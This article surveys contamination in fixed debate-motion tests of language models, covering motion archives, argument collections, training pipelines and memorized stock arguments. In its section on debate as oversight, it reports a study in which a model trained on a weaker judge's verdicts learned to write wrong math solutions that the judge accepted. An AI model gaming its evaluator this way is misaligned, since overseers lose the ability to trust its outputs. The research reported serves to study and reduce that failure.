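# Contamination and memorized arguments in fixed sets of debate motions

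## Debate motions as tests of language models, and what contamination means

A debate test evaluates large language models by having them argue against each other. A researcher picks a motion, which is a proposition to debate, and assigns one model to support it (PRO) and another to oppose it (CON). The models exchange speeches, and then a judge names a winner. Researchers usually run every model through the same fixed list of motions, called a motion set. People have argued many of these motions in public for years, and the text that models are trained on includes those arguments, so a model can win a debate by repeating a case it has read. How much this matters depends on how the test works and what its designers want to find out.

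### How a debate test runs

Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, used a typical procedure. They drew up 25 topics like "Can alternative energy effectively replace fossil fuels?" The first model opens with arguments for its side. The second rebuts them and gives evidence for the other side, and the two alternate for four rounds, each seeing everything said so far. A third model, GPT-4 in the main experiment, then reads the transcript and names the winner. GPT-4 was instructed to consider clarity, factual support, rebuttal, consistency and a few other qualities. It had no answer key, because such questions have no settled answer. Three student volunteers judged 50 of the debates each and agreed with GPT-4 81.3% of the time, a respectable rate, though they disagreed with nearly one verdict in five.

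Other researchers change parts of this setup. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched one model against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn debates, each rated by five people; the model won 51.2%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters write each round's speech at the same time, because earlier work found that judges can favor whoever speaks second.

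### Ranking debaters, or finding the truth

Some researchers rank language models by having them debate. Moniri and colleagues compared nine models this way and got an order close to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. They concede that a judge rewards whichever model sounds more convincing. When they asked GPT-4 for the main reason behind its verdicts, clarity and coherence were the most decisive factors.

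The other use of debate comes from AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In their zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The measure of success is how often the judge reaches the right answer, rather than which agent wins, so the question must have a right answer.

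Results on this second use are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, while accuracy among people who heard a single advisor, right half the time, fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro and colleagues also found a gain for human judges, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker models acting as judges improved in some settings and got worse in others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on code and logic puzzles helped in three of five pairings of models. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

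These numbers matter because developers could use debate to train models as well as to test them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that this judge accepted. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic argued against each solution.

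### Policy, value and factual motions

The two uses call for different motions. A policy motion proposes an action, such as "This house would ban smartphones in schools." ("The house" is the traditional debating term for the assembly that votes.) A value motion asks for a judgment of worth, such as whether the smartphone has made childhood worse. Evidence is relevant to both kinds, but facts alone can't settle them. A factual motion is either true or false. For example, Rahman and colleagues discuss the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks. They excluded claims whose truth depends heavily on the date, because the correct answer to a factual motion can change.

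Exam questions can supply factual motions in bulk. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, took 50 questions from a multiple-choice benchmark and removed the wrong options. PRO defends the official answer, CON invents and defends an alternative, and the judge decides between them without knowing which answer is official.

These types of motion overlap. Whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels sounds like a factual question, but it has no agreed answer, and a debate on it soon turns to what governments should pay for.

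### Side swaps, ratings and the reuse of motions

The two sides of a motion are rarely equally easy to argue, and a judge may favor whoever speaks first or last. Researchers therefore use a side swap, running the same motion twice with the same two models and exchanging PRO and CON. This cancels the advantage of arguing the easier side, but not every effect of a judge's uneven reading. Moniri and colleagues count a topic as won only when one model wins both debates. By that rule, the largest Llama 2 model beat the smallest on nine of the 25 topics and lost on none, leaving sixteen undecided.

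To turn many such results into a ranking, researchers often fit Bradley-Terry ratings. Every model gets one number, r, and the fitting procedure looks for the numbers that best match the observed wins and losses under this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means that the stronger model wins about 73% of the time, and 2 means about 88%. Published tables often rescale the ratings into the thousands. A model's rating also depends on which other models are included. Cao and Zhao found that adding a single new model could move an existing model's rating from 1963 to 1981, and they chose another rating system for that reason. More important here, each model has a single rating for all motions. If a model's training data included a great deal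 about half the motions and nothing about the rest, its rating combines two quite different levels of performance.

Reusing one list of motions keeps comparisons fair. If one model debates smartphones and another debates monetary policy, a gap in their results may come from the motions. Reuse also saves work. Cao and Zhao keep 5,500 finished debates among eleven models, so a new model needs to debate only a few of the eleven. Carro and colleagues built 100 pairs of true and false statements by hand, and reusing them avoids repeating that work for every new model. But the longer a list stays in use, the more likely it is to end up in training data. Moniri and colleagues turned to debates partly because this happens to fixed sets of questions, but they published their 25 topics with the paper, which exposes the topics to the same risk.

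### What counts as contamination

A test is contaminated when a model's training data includes material from or about the test and, as a result, the model's score no longer measures what the testers intended. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who each score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. On their account, having seen material beforehand is harmless in itself and becomes contamination when it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the ability the testers claim to measure.

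Writers differ on what counts as "material about a test." *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) includes paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions, which can arrive through blog posts and teaching materials. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) goes further and includes any neighboring information that is enough to point toward the correct answer. If a good case is treated as the "correct answer" in a debate, a literal reading of this definition would count almost every motion worth debating as contaminated, since a controversy is by definition something people have written about.

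*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, grades a model's exposure to a test in four increasing levels: content derived from the test, information about the test, the test questions, and the questions with their answers. The last level does the most damage and is the easiest to detect. This scale suits exams, but a different division is more useful for debates because the arguments matter more than the motion.

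### Four things a model may have seen

Take the motion "This house would ban smartphones in schools."

A model may have seen the wording of a motion before, which is called motion exposure. This alone helps it little. If the motion proposes a ban, a debater that has seen it on a list of classroom topics might know that people usually argue about whether the ban covers lunch breaks, but a judge gains almost nothing.

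Argument exposure can happen even if a model has never seen the motion's wording. For a motion on banning phones in schools, a newspaper column on teenagers' attention spans can be enough. From such reading, PRO can argue that phones cause distraction, bullying and lost sleep, while CON can argue that parents need to reach their children and that teachers would spend lessons confiscating phones. A debater that has read hundreds of these pieces can produce a fluent opening speech without working anything out. A judge that knows the standard case may also fill in a step that the speaker left out and give the speaker credit for it.

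Transcripts of earlier debates also show the order in which arguments and replies were made. If CON brings up the worried parents, PRO has seen the reply that the school office has a telephone, and perhaps also what CON said next. Such transcripts are easy to find publicly. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) transcribed 32 tournament debates, 256 speeches in all, from YouTube videos.

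The fourth thing is the verdict or the correct answer. Tiwari and colleagues attach the official scores and rankings to their transcripts to test whether models can judge as trained humans do. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) also tests model judges on debate speeches. A model judge whose training data included the official results could reproduce them without weighing the speeches. A verdict is much less useful to a model debater, since knowing that PRO won a school final on smartphones shows at best which case was better received that day.

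With a factual motion, the judge may have memorized the answer itself. If the motion is that exam results rise in schools that ban smartphones, a judge that has memorized the research can answer correctly without using the debate, and the debate will appear to have led it to the truth. Carro and colleagues guard against this by recording each judge's belief before the debate starts. In one setting, GPT-5.2 picked the correct statement 84.9% of the time before reading any debate and 90.4% afterwards, so most of its final accuracy did not come from the debate.

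### A motion has no answer to copy

A model can score well on a multiple-choice exam by repeating leaked answers it has memorized. Cao and Zhao tested how such a model debates. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on their 50 test questions, and its exam accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. In debates on the same questions, it won 46% of the time against the version from before this training. With 50 questions argued from both sides, chance shifts the win rate by about five points, so the training made no clear difference to its debating.

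Cao and Zhao's experiment supports the claim that a memorized answer is little use to a debater, which is narrower than their conclusion that debate resists contamination. They trained the model on exam questions, not on finished speeches about them, so the result may not apply to a model that has read such speeches.

Research on exams gives only partial guidance about that position. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded equivalents of test questions. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points, even on questions from the same test whose equivalents they had left out. Training on texts that merely resembled the questions had almost no effect. Such texts may well be enough to help in a debate, because a debater can use a paragraph about phones and attention spans as an argument.

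Whether repeating a memorized argument is cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure, and human debate formats differ in how much they rely on prior reading. In policy debate, organizers release the topic as much as a year ahead and the contest depends on evidence, so debaters are expected to read about the topic beforehand. In the British Parliamentary format, which *DebateBench* uses, teams get 15 minutes to prepare without the internet, which pushes them to reason from principles and plausible scenarios. If a model has already read about smartphones, that does little harm to a test of how well it knows the smartphone controversy, but it can invalidate a test of reasoning on an unfamiliar question.

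Many debate tests do not choose between measuring knowledge and measuring reasoning. Moniri and colleagues say that their test assesses both domain knowledge and argumentative reasoning, so a win could come from either. Keeping the motions private would not separate the two. Angulo and colleagues point out that a private test set protects only against leakage of the test questions, not against exposure to the source material behind them. If a researcher writes a new motion about smartphones and shows it to nobody, the training data will still contain opinion columns about smartphones.

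## Public motion lists and argument collections that models may have read

Besides opinion columns, a model's training data may include material made for debating. Debaters, teachers and researchers publish motions and arguments online, often sorted by side, and several of these collections are large. Some contain only the wording of motions, while others add arguments, whole speeches or results that a debater could use to build a case. Researchers also take test motions from these sources, which makes it more likely that the material was in a model's training data.

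### Tournament archives

At the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), the largest debating competition in the world, every team debates nine motions over three days before the knockout rounds. Debating societies later copy the motions to their own websites. For example, Tokyo Debate's *World Universities Debating Championships* is an open web page that lists them by year. The 2021 motions include "TH opposes the glorification of professional e-sports players," where TH stands for "this house." Notes explain difficult terms, such as "folk saints." A model that has read a list like this has seen the motions but little else.

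Schools have similar lists. *Moot Bank*, a page from New Zealand, collects motions from the national school championships and the World Schools' Debating Championships. Its compilers suggest it as a source of motions for other tournaments, so a motion on such a list can be debated again, with new speeches each time. PolyU English Debate Club's *Resources* page for student debaters links to DebateData.io, a searchable database of motions from tournaments worldwide.

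Tournaments also publish results. Yale IV's *Motion Statistics* (2022) covers a university tournament in the British Parliamentary format, where two teams argue each side and each team earns zero to three points. One motion held that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, should prioritize relieving short-term suffering over protecting the distant future. Over 30 debates, the supporting teams averaged 1.47 points and the opposing teams 1.53. A model could learn from these averages that the motion is nearly balanced, but not how to argue either side. It could learn far more from the 240 speeches given in those debates, but probably nobody recorded most of them.

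The University of Vermont's *Watch Videos About the WUDC Format* lists dozens of recorded debates and lectures, including the 2012 WUDC final in Manila. A model that trains on text can learn from a video only after someone has transcribed it, but transcription now takes little work. Tiwari and colleagues transcribed about 36 hours of recordings from the WUDC, the LSE Open and other tournaments. Speech-recognition software made a rough transcript, GPT-4o mini corrected the spelling and grammar, and people checked the result.

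Competitive debate seems to have been slow to reach public datasets. When LAION, a nonprofit that releases data for training AI, introduced a competitive-debate dataset, it complained that such data is scarce because the people who produce it restrict access or archive it badly. A video of a debate speech online is therefore weak evidence that any model was trained on the speech.

### Arguments sorted by side

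Kialo is a website where users build debates together as trees, with the motion at the root and each argument supporting or attacking the claim above it. In *AI in the Gray*, Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues (2023) collected about 2,900 popular Kialo debates with an average of 131 arguments each, or roughly 380,000 arguments in total. The median debate had 52, so a minority of long debates supplied much of the total.

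Kialo is unusually good reading for a debater because its argument trees contain little padding and follow the order of a real exchange. Moderators check that each contribution is relevant and doesn't repeat an argument further up. Along a path from the root to a leaf, someone makes a claim, someone else objects, and a third person answers the objection. Most debates also have roughly equal numbers of supporting and attacking arguments.

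Debatabase, from the International Debate Education Association (IDEA), has over 700 topics with arguments on both sides, according to PolyU English Debate Club's page. Each political topic includes points for and against, suggested support for each point and counterpoint, and a bibliography, according to *International Debate Education Association*, an entry in Lesson Planet's catalog of teaching materials. If a test motion matches one of these topics, a model that has memorized the page can reproduce a full opening speech and the standard replies to it.

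University of the West's *A-Z Resource List & FAQs*, a library guide for students, describes the *New York Times* feature "Room for Debate" as a place where outside experts and commentators discuss current issues. The same guide recommends ProCon.org, which sorts its material by side. "Room for Debate" is less structured, so a model trained on it would have to infer which side of a given motion each named contributor's opinion supports.

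### IBM's Project Debater

In February 2019 IBM's Project Debater, an automatic debating system, debated the expert debater Harish Natarajan on the motion "We should subsidize preschool." IBM had chosen the motion from the test set it held out for evaluation. According to Slonim (2021), in *Advances in Debating Technologies*, the system received hundreds of press articles and millions of video views, and the full debate is on YouTube. The motion may have been a fair test in 2019, but it would be a poor choice for testing a current model, which may have read arguments from the debate.

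Unlike a present-day language model, Project Debater built its arguments by searching news and journal articles for claims and evidence on each motion and combining them with arguments that people had prepared in advance. It searched about 400 million articles, or some 10 billion sentences, from the commercial archive LexisNexis. To teach the system to recognize arguments, IBM's team labeled about 200,000 sentences by hand, covering 192 motions for training and 47 for development. About a third of the sentences were arguments. For rebuttals, the system also used points from iDebate, the site that hosts Debatabase. A later model's training data could therefore include the same point twice, once from the original site and once from research material derived from it.

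IBM has released many datasets from Project Debater. Neurohive's *More Than 10 NLP Datasets Available from IBM's Project Debater* sorts them into five groups and says that researchers had to fill in a request form to download them. Such a form stops an ordinary web crawler. One of the datasets, *A Recorded Debating Dataset*, contains 60 speeches by professional debaters, each in five formats, including corrected transcripts.

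A larger set of speeches is now on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, and can be downloaded without such a form. Sternlicht and colleagues use 631 of the speeches, which cover 76 topics and average 614 words. Human experts delivered 152 of them, and older automatic systems produced the other 479. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how good an opening speech it was for its side.

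The collection therefore gives a model finished speeches and some indication of which ones people liked. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write two new speeches on each topic, and all five of their model judges rated these above the human experts' speeches. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 may have trained on some of the experts' speeches, which IBM gathered for a 2021 paper. Even without them, it could have learned arguments from other published writing, since the topics include widely discussed ones such as genetic engineering. The comparison is evidence that GPT-4.1 writes strong speeches on familiar topics, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on unfamiliar ones.

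### OpenDebateEvidence

The largest collection comes from American school and college debate, where teams post the evidence they have used on OpenCaseList so that opponents can prepare. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) compiles these files from 2014 to 2022 into a public dataset of 3,512,280 full-text documents. The documents come from 1,366 schools and cover only 68 topics, or about 52,000 documents per topic. They average 5,270 characters each, for a total of about 18.5 billion characters.

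Each document is a "card," named for the cardboard onto which debaters used to glue passages cut from magazines. The main text is an excerpt from an article, book or report. Above it the debater writes a "tag," a one-sided summary of what the passage is supposed to prove. The "pocket" label gives the speech the card belongs to, such as the first speech against the motion, and the "hat" label gives the broader argument, such as "Oil Disadvantage." Underlining and highlighting mark the important words and the parts the debater reads aloud.

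These labels add information that the original article lacks. A model that reads a card quoting a report on oil prices also learns which side can use the report, for which argument and at what stage of the debate. Roush and colleagues add that debaters often write the tag first and then look for a passage to fit it, so the tags record what debaters wanted to claim and may go beyond what the passages support.

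About two-thirds of the evidence comes from policy debate, where one broad topic lasts a whole year. Most of the rest comes from Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format that puts more weight on ethics and changes topic every two months. An earlier dataset, DebateSum, has 240,566 examples, mostly from summer camps where students prepare for the season. The newer dataset also has evidence teams used during the season, including answers to arguments their opponents had been making.

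Roush and colleagues also trained models on the collection, which provides rare evidence of how that training changes a model. The models were trained to read a card's text and write a short summary of its argument, like the tag. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (1 is perfect), started at 100.3 on 10,000 sampled documents. A standard round of training reduced it to 77.5, and training on a million examples reduced it to 21.8. GPT-4o's rating of how well the summaries supported the argument rose from 7.0 to 7.8 out of 10.

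Llama 3's perplexity before the training is more relevant to contamination than the improvement is. It would have been near 1 if the model had memorized these documents. Llama 3 clearly had not memorized the sample as a whole, even though it came out in 2024, after all of the debates in the collection. It could still have memorized a minority of the documents, because the perplexity is an average, and a model can know an argument well without being able to predict the exact words of a card. The experiment also included no debates, so it doesn't show how much the training would have helped a model win one.

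### From a website to a model

A collection can reach a model by several routes, most of which start with a web crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Sites can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt and restrict the use of their content in their terms of service. The file and the terms often conflict, and a crawler can ignore the file. Ghafouri and colleagues collected Kialo's popular debates in 2023 with a program they wrote to gather the entire tree of each debate. A general crawler might save only the part of the tree that appears when the page first loads.

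Developers then filter the crawled text to remove spam, menus and other text that is unlikely to help. This probably removes more motions than arguments. For example, a filter that keeps only lines ending in a full stop would delete the e-sports motion from Tokyo Debate's page, which has no full stop, but keep a paragraph explaining why people should not glorify e-sports players. A model may therefore have read arguments about a motion even if the motion itself is missing from its training data.

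The next step is deduplication, which removes repeated text. Debate evidence needs it because many teams use the same card, and Roush and colleagues describe one version in detail. Their program splits each card into sentences, strips out everything but letters, and ignores very short sentences. It then groups cards that share many sentences in similar positions and picks one card to represent each group. This catches a passage that forty teams have copied, but if forty teams make the same point from forty different articles, the point will still appear forty times in the training data of a model that trains on those articles.

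Developers can also add debate material deliberately in later training. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a debating system that prepares by working out likely attacks and replies. To choose among them, it estimates how strongly one argument supports or undermines another, using two small models trained on Kialo debates about 741 motions, where people had rated the impact of each argument. The models matched the human ratings 67% of the time for support and 72% for rebuttal. The Kialo data influences which arguments TreeDebater picks, while a larger model writes the speeches.

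Models can also learn from text that other models derived from a collection. To look for political bias, Ghafouri and colleagues put about 2,800 Kialo topics to seven language models and asked one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for the pros and cons of each. Publishing answers like these creates a second collection of arguments on Kialo's topics, in new words that a text search for the original would miss. Spiesberger and colleagues' results on reworded exam questions suggest that such copies could matter, though the size of the effect may differ in debates.

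Transcripts of debates between models are a more direct case. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, ran 426 eight-turn debates in six languages, then the same number again with an instruction to bring in new arguments. Cao and Zhao's archive of finished debates is another example. If researchers publish such transcripts, later models can read complete cases on the exact motions used in a test. Withholding them avoids this but makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

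Finally, a debater can use a search engine to find evidence, as TreeDebater and the system it competed against both did. Wang and colleagues say they took only the motions from their sources, not the background materials or transcripts. The researchers therefore didn't give the debaters that material, but a search on a motion could still bring up the page it came from. This can affect a speech in much the same way as contamination, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense because nothing has entered the training data.

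### Which sources are known to be in training data

The strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further. Roush and colleagues report fine-tuning Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on OpenDebateEvidence. Wang and colleagues report using Kialo to train two scoring models built from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Researchers also used IBM's labeled sentences to train a version of BERT, an older language model, to recognize arguments. These are all specialized models, not chatbots that a typical debate test would rank.

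The presence of debate material in the large web corpora used to train general models, such as C4 and Dolma, is inferred from its accessibility. Tournament pages and Debatabase are on the open web, OpenDebateEvidence and IBM's speeches are free to download, and a program has collected Kialo's argument trees. It would be surprising if no general model had been trained on any of this. But the presence of any one source in a particular corpus, including "Room for Debate," is still presumed.

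Researchers with access to a corpus can count the pages from a given domain, such as kialo.com, or search the text for distinctive sentences from the source. A high page count may consist largely of menus and user profiles. A matching sentence shows that the corpus contains that passage, but the search can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can't run either check on a model whose developer keeps its training data private, as is the case for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two most prominent models in Lai's debates.

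Indirect evidence is hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with human contributions on Kialo and found that the model did about as well as the contributors in every field except philosophy, where its specialist vocabulary was narrower. A model trained on Kialo might well produce this result, but so might one trained on newspapers, since Kialo's users read newspapers too.

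### Where current tests get their motions

Lai's 71 motions come from an archive of WUDC tournaments from 2023 to 2026. Wang and colleagues began with 52 motions from the debate website Open to Debate, the *New York Times* opinion section, earlier debating systems, and an Anthropic dataset on persuasion. Two expert debaters rated how polarizing each motion was, and the researchers kept the 13 least polarizing, none of which came from the Anthropic dataset.

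| Motion set | Source of the motions | What the source offers besides the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lai: 71 motions | WUDC archive, 2023–2026 | Video of some WUDC debates |
| Wang and colleagues: 13 motions | Open to Debate (8), *New York Times* opinion section (3), a dataset of Oxford-style debates (1), an earlier debating system (1) | Background articles and some debate transcripts |
| Tiwari and colleagues: 32 debates | WUDC, LSE Open and other tournaments | Full speeches on video, official scores and rankings |
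| Sternlicht and colleagues: 76 topics | IBM's Project Debater | 631 speeches with human ratings |
| Ghafouri and colleagues: about 2,800 topics | Kialo | Trees of supporting and attacking arguments |

Whether an overlap in the table spoils a result depends on what the researchers compare. Wang and colleagues asked people to compare two debating systems that ran on the same language model, first Gemini 2.0 Flash and then DeepSeek-V3. Both systems could use whatever the model had read about the debt ceiling or labor unions, so the exposure largely cancels out. But only one of them, TreeDebater, had scoring models trained on Kialo, which gave it an extra source of help if some of Kialo's 741 motions cover the same topics as the 13 test motions.

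Lai's design has a similar protection. To test whether models return to earlier arguments more often in some languages than in others, Lai compares debates on each motion with English debates on the same motion, with the same models in the same roles. Debates in Chinese repeated earlier points more than debates in English by all three of Lai's similarity measures. A motion covered heavily in every model's training data could lead to more repetition or less, but it would be the same motion in both languages. The protection is only partial, since a model's training data may cover a motion much more in English than in Chinese.

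Ranking the four models on the same 71 motions may mix motions that all four could have read about with motions that perhaps only one or two could have. The models came out in 2025 and 2026, about two years or more after the 2023 tournament's motions became public, but the 2026 tournament may have taken place after some of their training cutoffs. Splitting the results by tournament year would be a simple first check, although with about 18 motions per year it could detect only a large difference.

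Researchers also reuse motions from earlier tests. Wang and colleagues took "Developed countries should impose a fat tax" from Agent4Debate, the system that TreeDebater competed against. They took their motion on rationing health care from a dataset of Oxford-style debates that other researchers studied in 2016. Reuse makes results easier to compare with earlier work, but it also favors old motions, on which people have had the most time to publish speeches, articles and transcripts.

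## Stock arguments and the difference between reciting and reasoning

A model can repeat known arguments on new motions as well as old ones, because many stock arguments, such as the claim that bans create black markets, recur from debate to debate. Good human debaters use that claim all the time, so reusing a known argument can't be a fault in itself. A model is at fault when it recites, which means producing a known case without fitting it to the motion's details or to the opponent's speeches.

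### Fifteen minutes to prepare

Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams of two have 15 minutes to prepare, during which they may talk only to each other and use no electronic devices except a stopwatch and an offline dictionary. According to Snider's *Debating WSDC Impromptu Motions* (2014), school debaters at the World Schools' championships get an hour for impromptu rounds, with a dictionary and an almanac. Debaters can't research a topic such as the organ trade under these conditions, so they rely on arguments they have refined in earlier debates.

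Coaches openly teach stock arguments. *There is no spoon*, a guide by the former world championship runner-up Sonnreich, describes "cookie cutter" debates, in which the same issues return under different topics. Whether the motion would ban drugs, gambling or prostitution, the teams end up arguing about consumer protection, product quality, tax revenue and how to minimize harm. A novice who knows this can build a consistent case on an unfamiliar topic. Sonnreich doubts that such a case would beat an experienced team, because better debaters adapt the principle to the topic. For example, the environmentalist James Lovelock supported nuclear power because he thought climate change was the greater danger. A debater who knows this can defend nuclear power on environmental grounds, while a novice might assume that a committed environmentalist must oppose it.

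The complaint about recitation is also very old. In *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric, described speakers who memorized passages on common questions, such as whether to believe witnesses, and inserted them into supposedly improvised speeches. He asked how such people could find arguments for a case with new features or answer points they did not expect. He added that hardly any commonplace fits a real case "unless some special link is provided to connect it with the subject." He did not object to commonplaces that arise from the case itself.

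### How much of a debate is stock argument

In *Argument Invention from First Principles* (2019), Bilu, Gera and colleagues tried to list the arguments that recur across debate motions. They grouped them into classes, each with a theme, two opposing claims about it, and a set of motions on which debaters could plausibly make those claims. In the black-market class, for example, one claim is that prohibiting something makes it less available and so less harmful, and the other is that prohibition backfires and increases demand. Two annotators saw 100 sample motions and wrote about 60 classes, which the researchers cut to 37. To qualify, a class had to apply to at least three motions that were not too similar.

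The annotators then matched motions to classes. Of the 100 sample motions, 92 fit at least one class, but the annotators had those motions in front of them when they wrote the classes. The 589 motions that the researchers collected afterwards are a better test, and 85% of them fit. Across all 689 motions, 87% matched at least one class, and the average motion matched 1.95. The largest class, about whether to keep a system that works or try something new, covers 211 motions, while the black-market class covers 35 and the class on self-determination covers only three. All of the motions combine an action from a fixed list, such as "ban" or "subsidize," with a topic that has a Wikipedia page, so motions with more unusual wording may fit less well.

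To check whether debaters make these claims, Bilu and colleagues used 184 recorded speeches by experienced debaters on motions that matched a class. Seven annotators judged whether each speaker had made the matching claims explicitly, implicitly or not at all. They found at least one claim in 87% of the speeches, but an explicit one in only 10%. Three of the classes are so general that almost any speech implies their claims. One consists of the claims that the thing under debate works efficiently and that it fails to achieve its goals. Without those three classes, the share of speeches with at least one claim falls to 62%, and the share of individual claims that annotators found in the matching speeches falls from 66% to 39%.

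Experienced debaters share themes much more than they share sentences. Shared themes are weak evidence of memorization, because someone who had never heard the black-market argument but thought carefully about a ban would probably ask what happens to the people who still want the banned thing.

### Debating systems that store arguments on purpose

Project Debater used stock arguments by design. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the argument knowledge base that Project Debater used alongside the news articles it searched. The knowledge base contained arguments, quotations, analogies and ways of framing the whole debate. People wrote these texts, or edited ones that software had extracted, and grouped them into thematic classes. For each motion, a classifier predicted which classes applied, and the system chose the texts from those classes that were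 closest in meaning to the motion.

The knowledge base also paired each general argument with a counterargument, which the system could deliver if it detected the argument in the opponent's speech. Certain words, such as "harmful," triggered their own prepared replies. For the few motions that matched a topic on iDebate, the system checked the opponent's speech for the arguments on that topic's page and answered with the response printed there. Across 78 motions that IBM used repeatedly for testing, the knowledge base supplied 27.0% of the system's words, compared with 41.8% from the news archive.

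Rebuttals written in advance work surprisingly often. *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (Orbach, Bilu and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of general claims, each with a rebuttal, that an expert debater wrote without seeing the motions used to test them. After editing, the set had 55 pairs. Annotators checked 103 cases in which a speaker had made one of the claims, and in 87% of them a majority found the prepared rebuttal plausible. The others failed because they did not fit the topic. For example, an opponent of a motion proposing goal-line technology in football might claim that it would cause greater problems in the future. The prepared rebuttal, that governments have obligations to their citizens here and now, did not fit because governments do not run football.

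Choosing the right class was harder than producing good material. In Bilu and colleagues' tests, a combination of six methods picked a suitable class 86% of the time when it could skip the half of the motions it was least sure about. Without the three very general classes, the figure was 75%. Slonim and colleagues describe one motion on which Project Debater chose an unsuitable class and its speeches filled with off-topic text. But on a motion to end mass surveillance, it opened with the importance of privacy, which suited the debate well.

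In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of speeches from 1,000 formal Chinese debates. They labeled the types of reasoning in each speech, such as analogy or expert opinion, and rated how well the speaker used them. During a new debate, the system retrieves similar speeches and looks for gaps in the opponent's logic. A language model uses both to write a speech, which the system revises until it passes a check for relevance and for arguing the assigned side.

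Li and colleagues compared R-Debater with a simpler system that pastes retrieved material into the model's instructions. Twenty university debaters read speeches from four systems for 32 held-out debates and picked their favorites. They chose R-Debater 76% of the time, a model with no retrieved material 8% of the time, and the simpler system never. The published percentages could come from as few as 38 choices, so the exact shares are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. On an automatic score, however, the simpler system beat the model without retrieval, mostly on use of facts. The earlier speeches it retrieved apparently gave it evidence without making its own speeches more convincing.

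When Li and colleagues removed the component that looks for gaps in the opponent's logic, R-Debater's automatic score fell from 0.831 to 0.761. Removing the labels for types of reasoning cut it to 0.528. Their worked example is less persuasive because it compares replies to a CON speech about young people challenging workplace culture when R-Debater was arguing PRO and the simpler system CON, so only R-Debater would be expected to rebut the speech.

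### What a language model may remember

An ordinary language model may have learned the exact text of an article, the content of a case without its wording, or only a general pattern such as "bans create black markets." Researchers can't look these up directly because the model has no labeled store of arguments.

Memorization of exact text is the easiest kind to test for. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) defines *verbatim memorization* as the exact reproduction of training text. It often results from many copies of the same passage. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted passages into training data, gave the models the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared the next 100 tokens the models generated with the original. They also inserted one of two paraphrases of a sentence and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. Models began to favor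 the inserted version after as few as four copies. This second test can detect weaker memorization, because a model may favor a wording that it could not reproduce.

A model can learn the content of a case without memorizing its wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models very often learn facts and styles from documents that they have not memorized verbatim. *Apertus* (2025) describes a pair of open models whose developers deliberately suppressed verbatim recall. They left some tokens out of what the models learned to predict, so that the models never learned an unbroken passage. Neither model recited the test passages, even those it had seen 128 times. If models learn arguments the way they learn facts, such a model could still know the whole case for banning smartphones in schools.

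A memorized case may come from several sources. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes research in which models assembled memories from partly overlapping training passages. Debate writing contains many such passages because dozens of columnists make the same point in slightly different words. A model could therefore produce a speech that nobody has published but that contains no new ideas.

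General patterns are the hardest to separate from reasoning. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes a kind of memorization in which the model remembers a template and fills in the predictable gaps. The study concerns exact copies of text, so it applies to arguments only by analogy. The black-market argument, for example, is a template with gaps for the banned thing, the buyers, the sellers and the danger. A debater can fill these gaps carelessly or can first check that the motion has something that fits each one.

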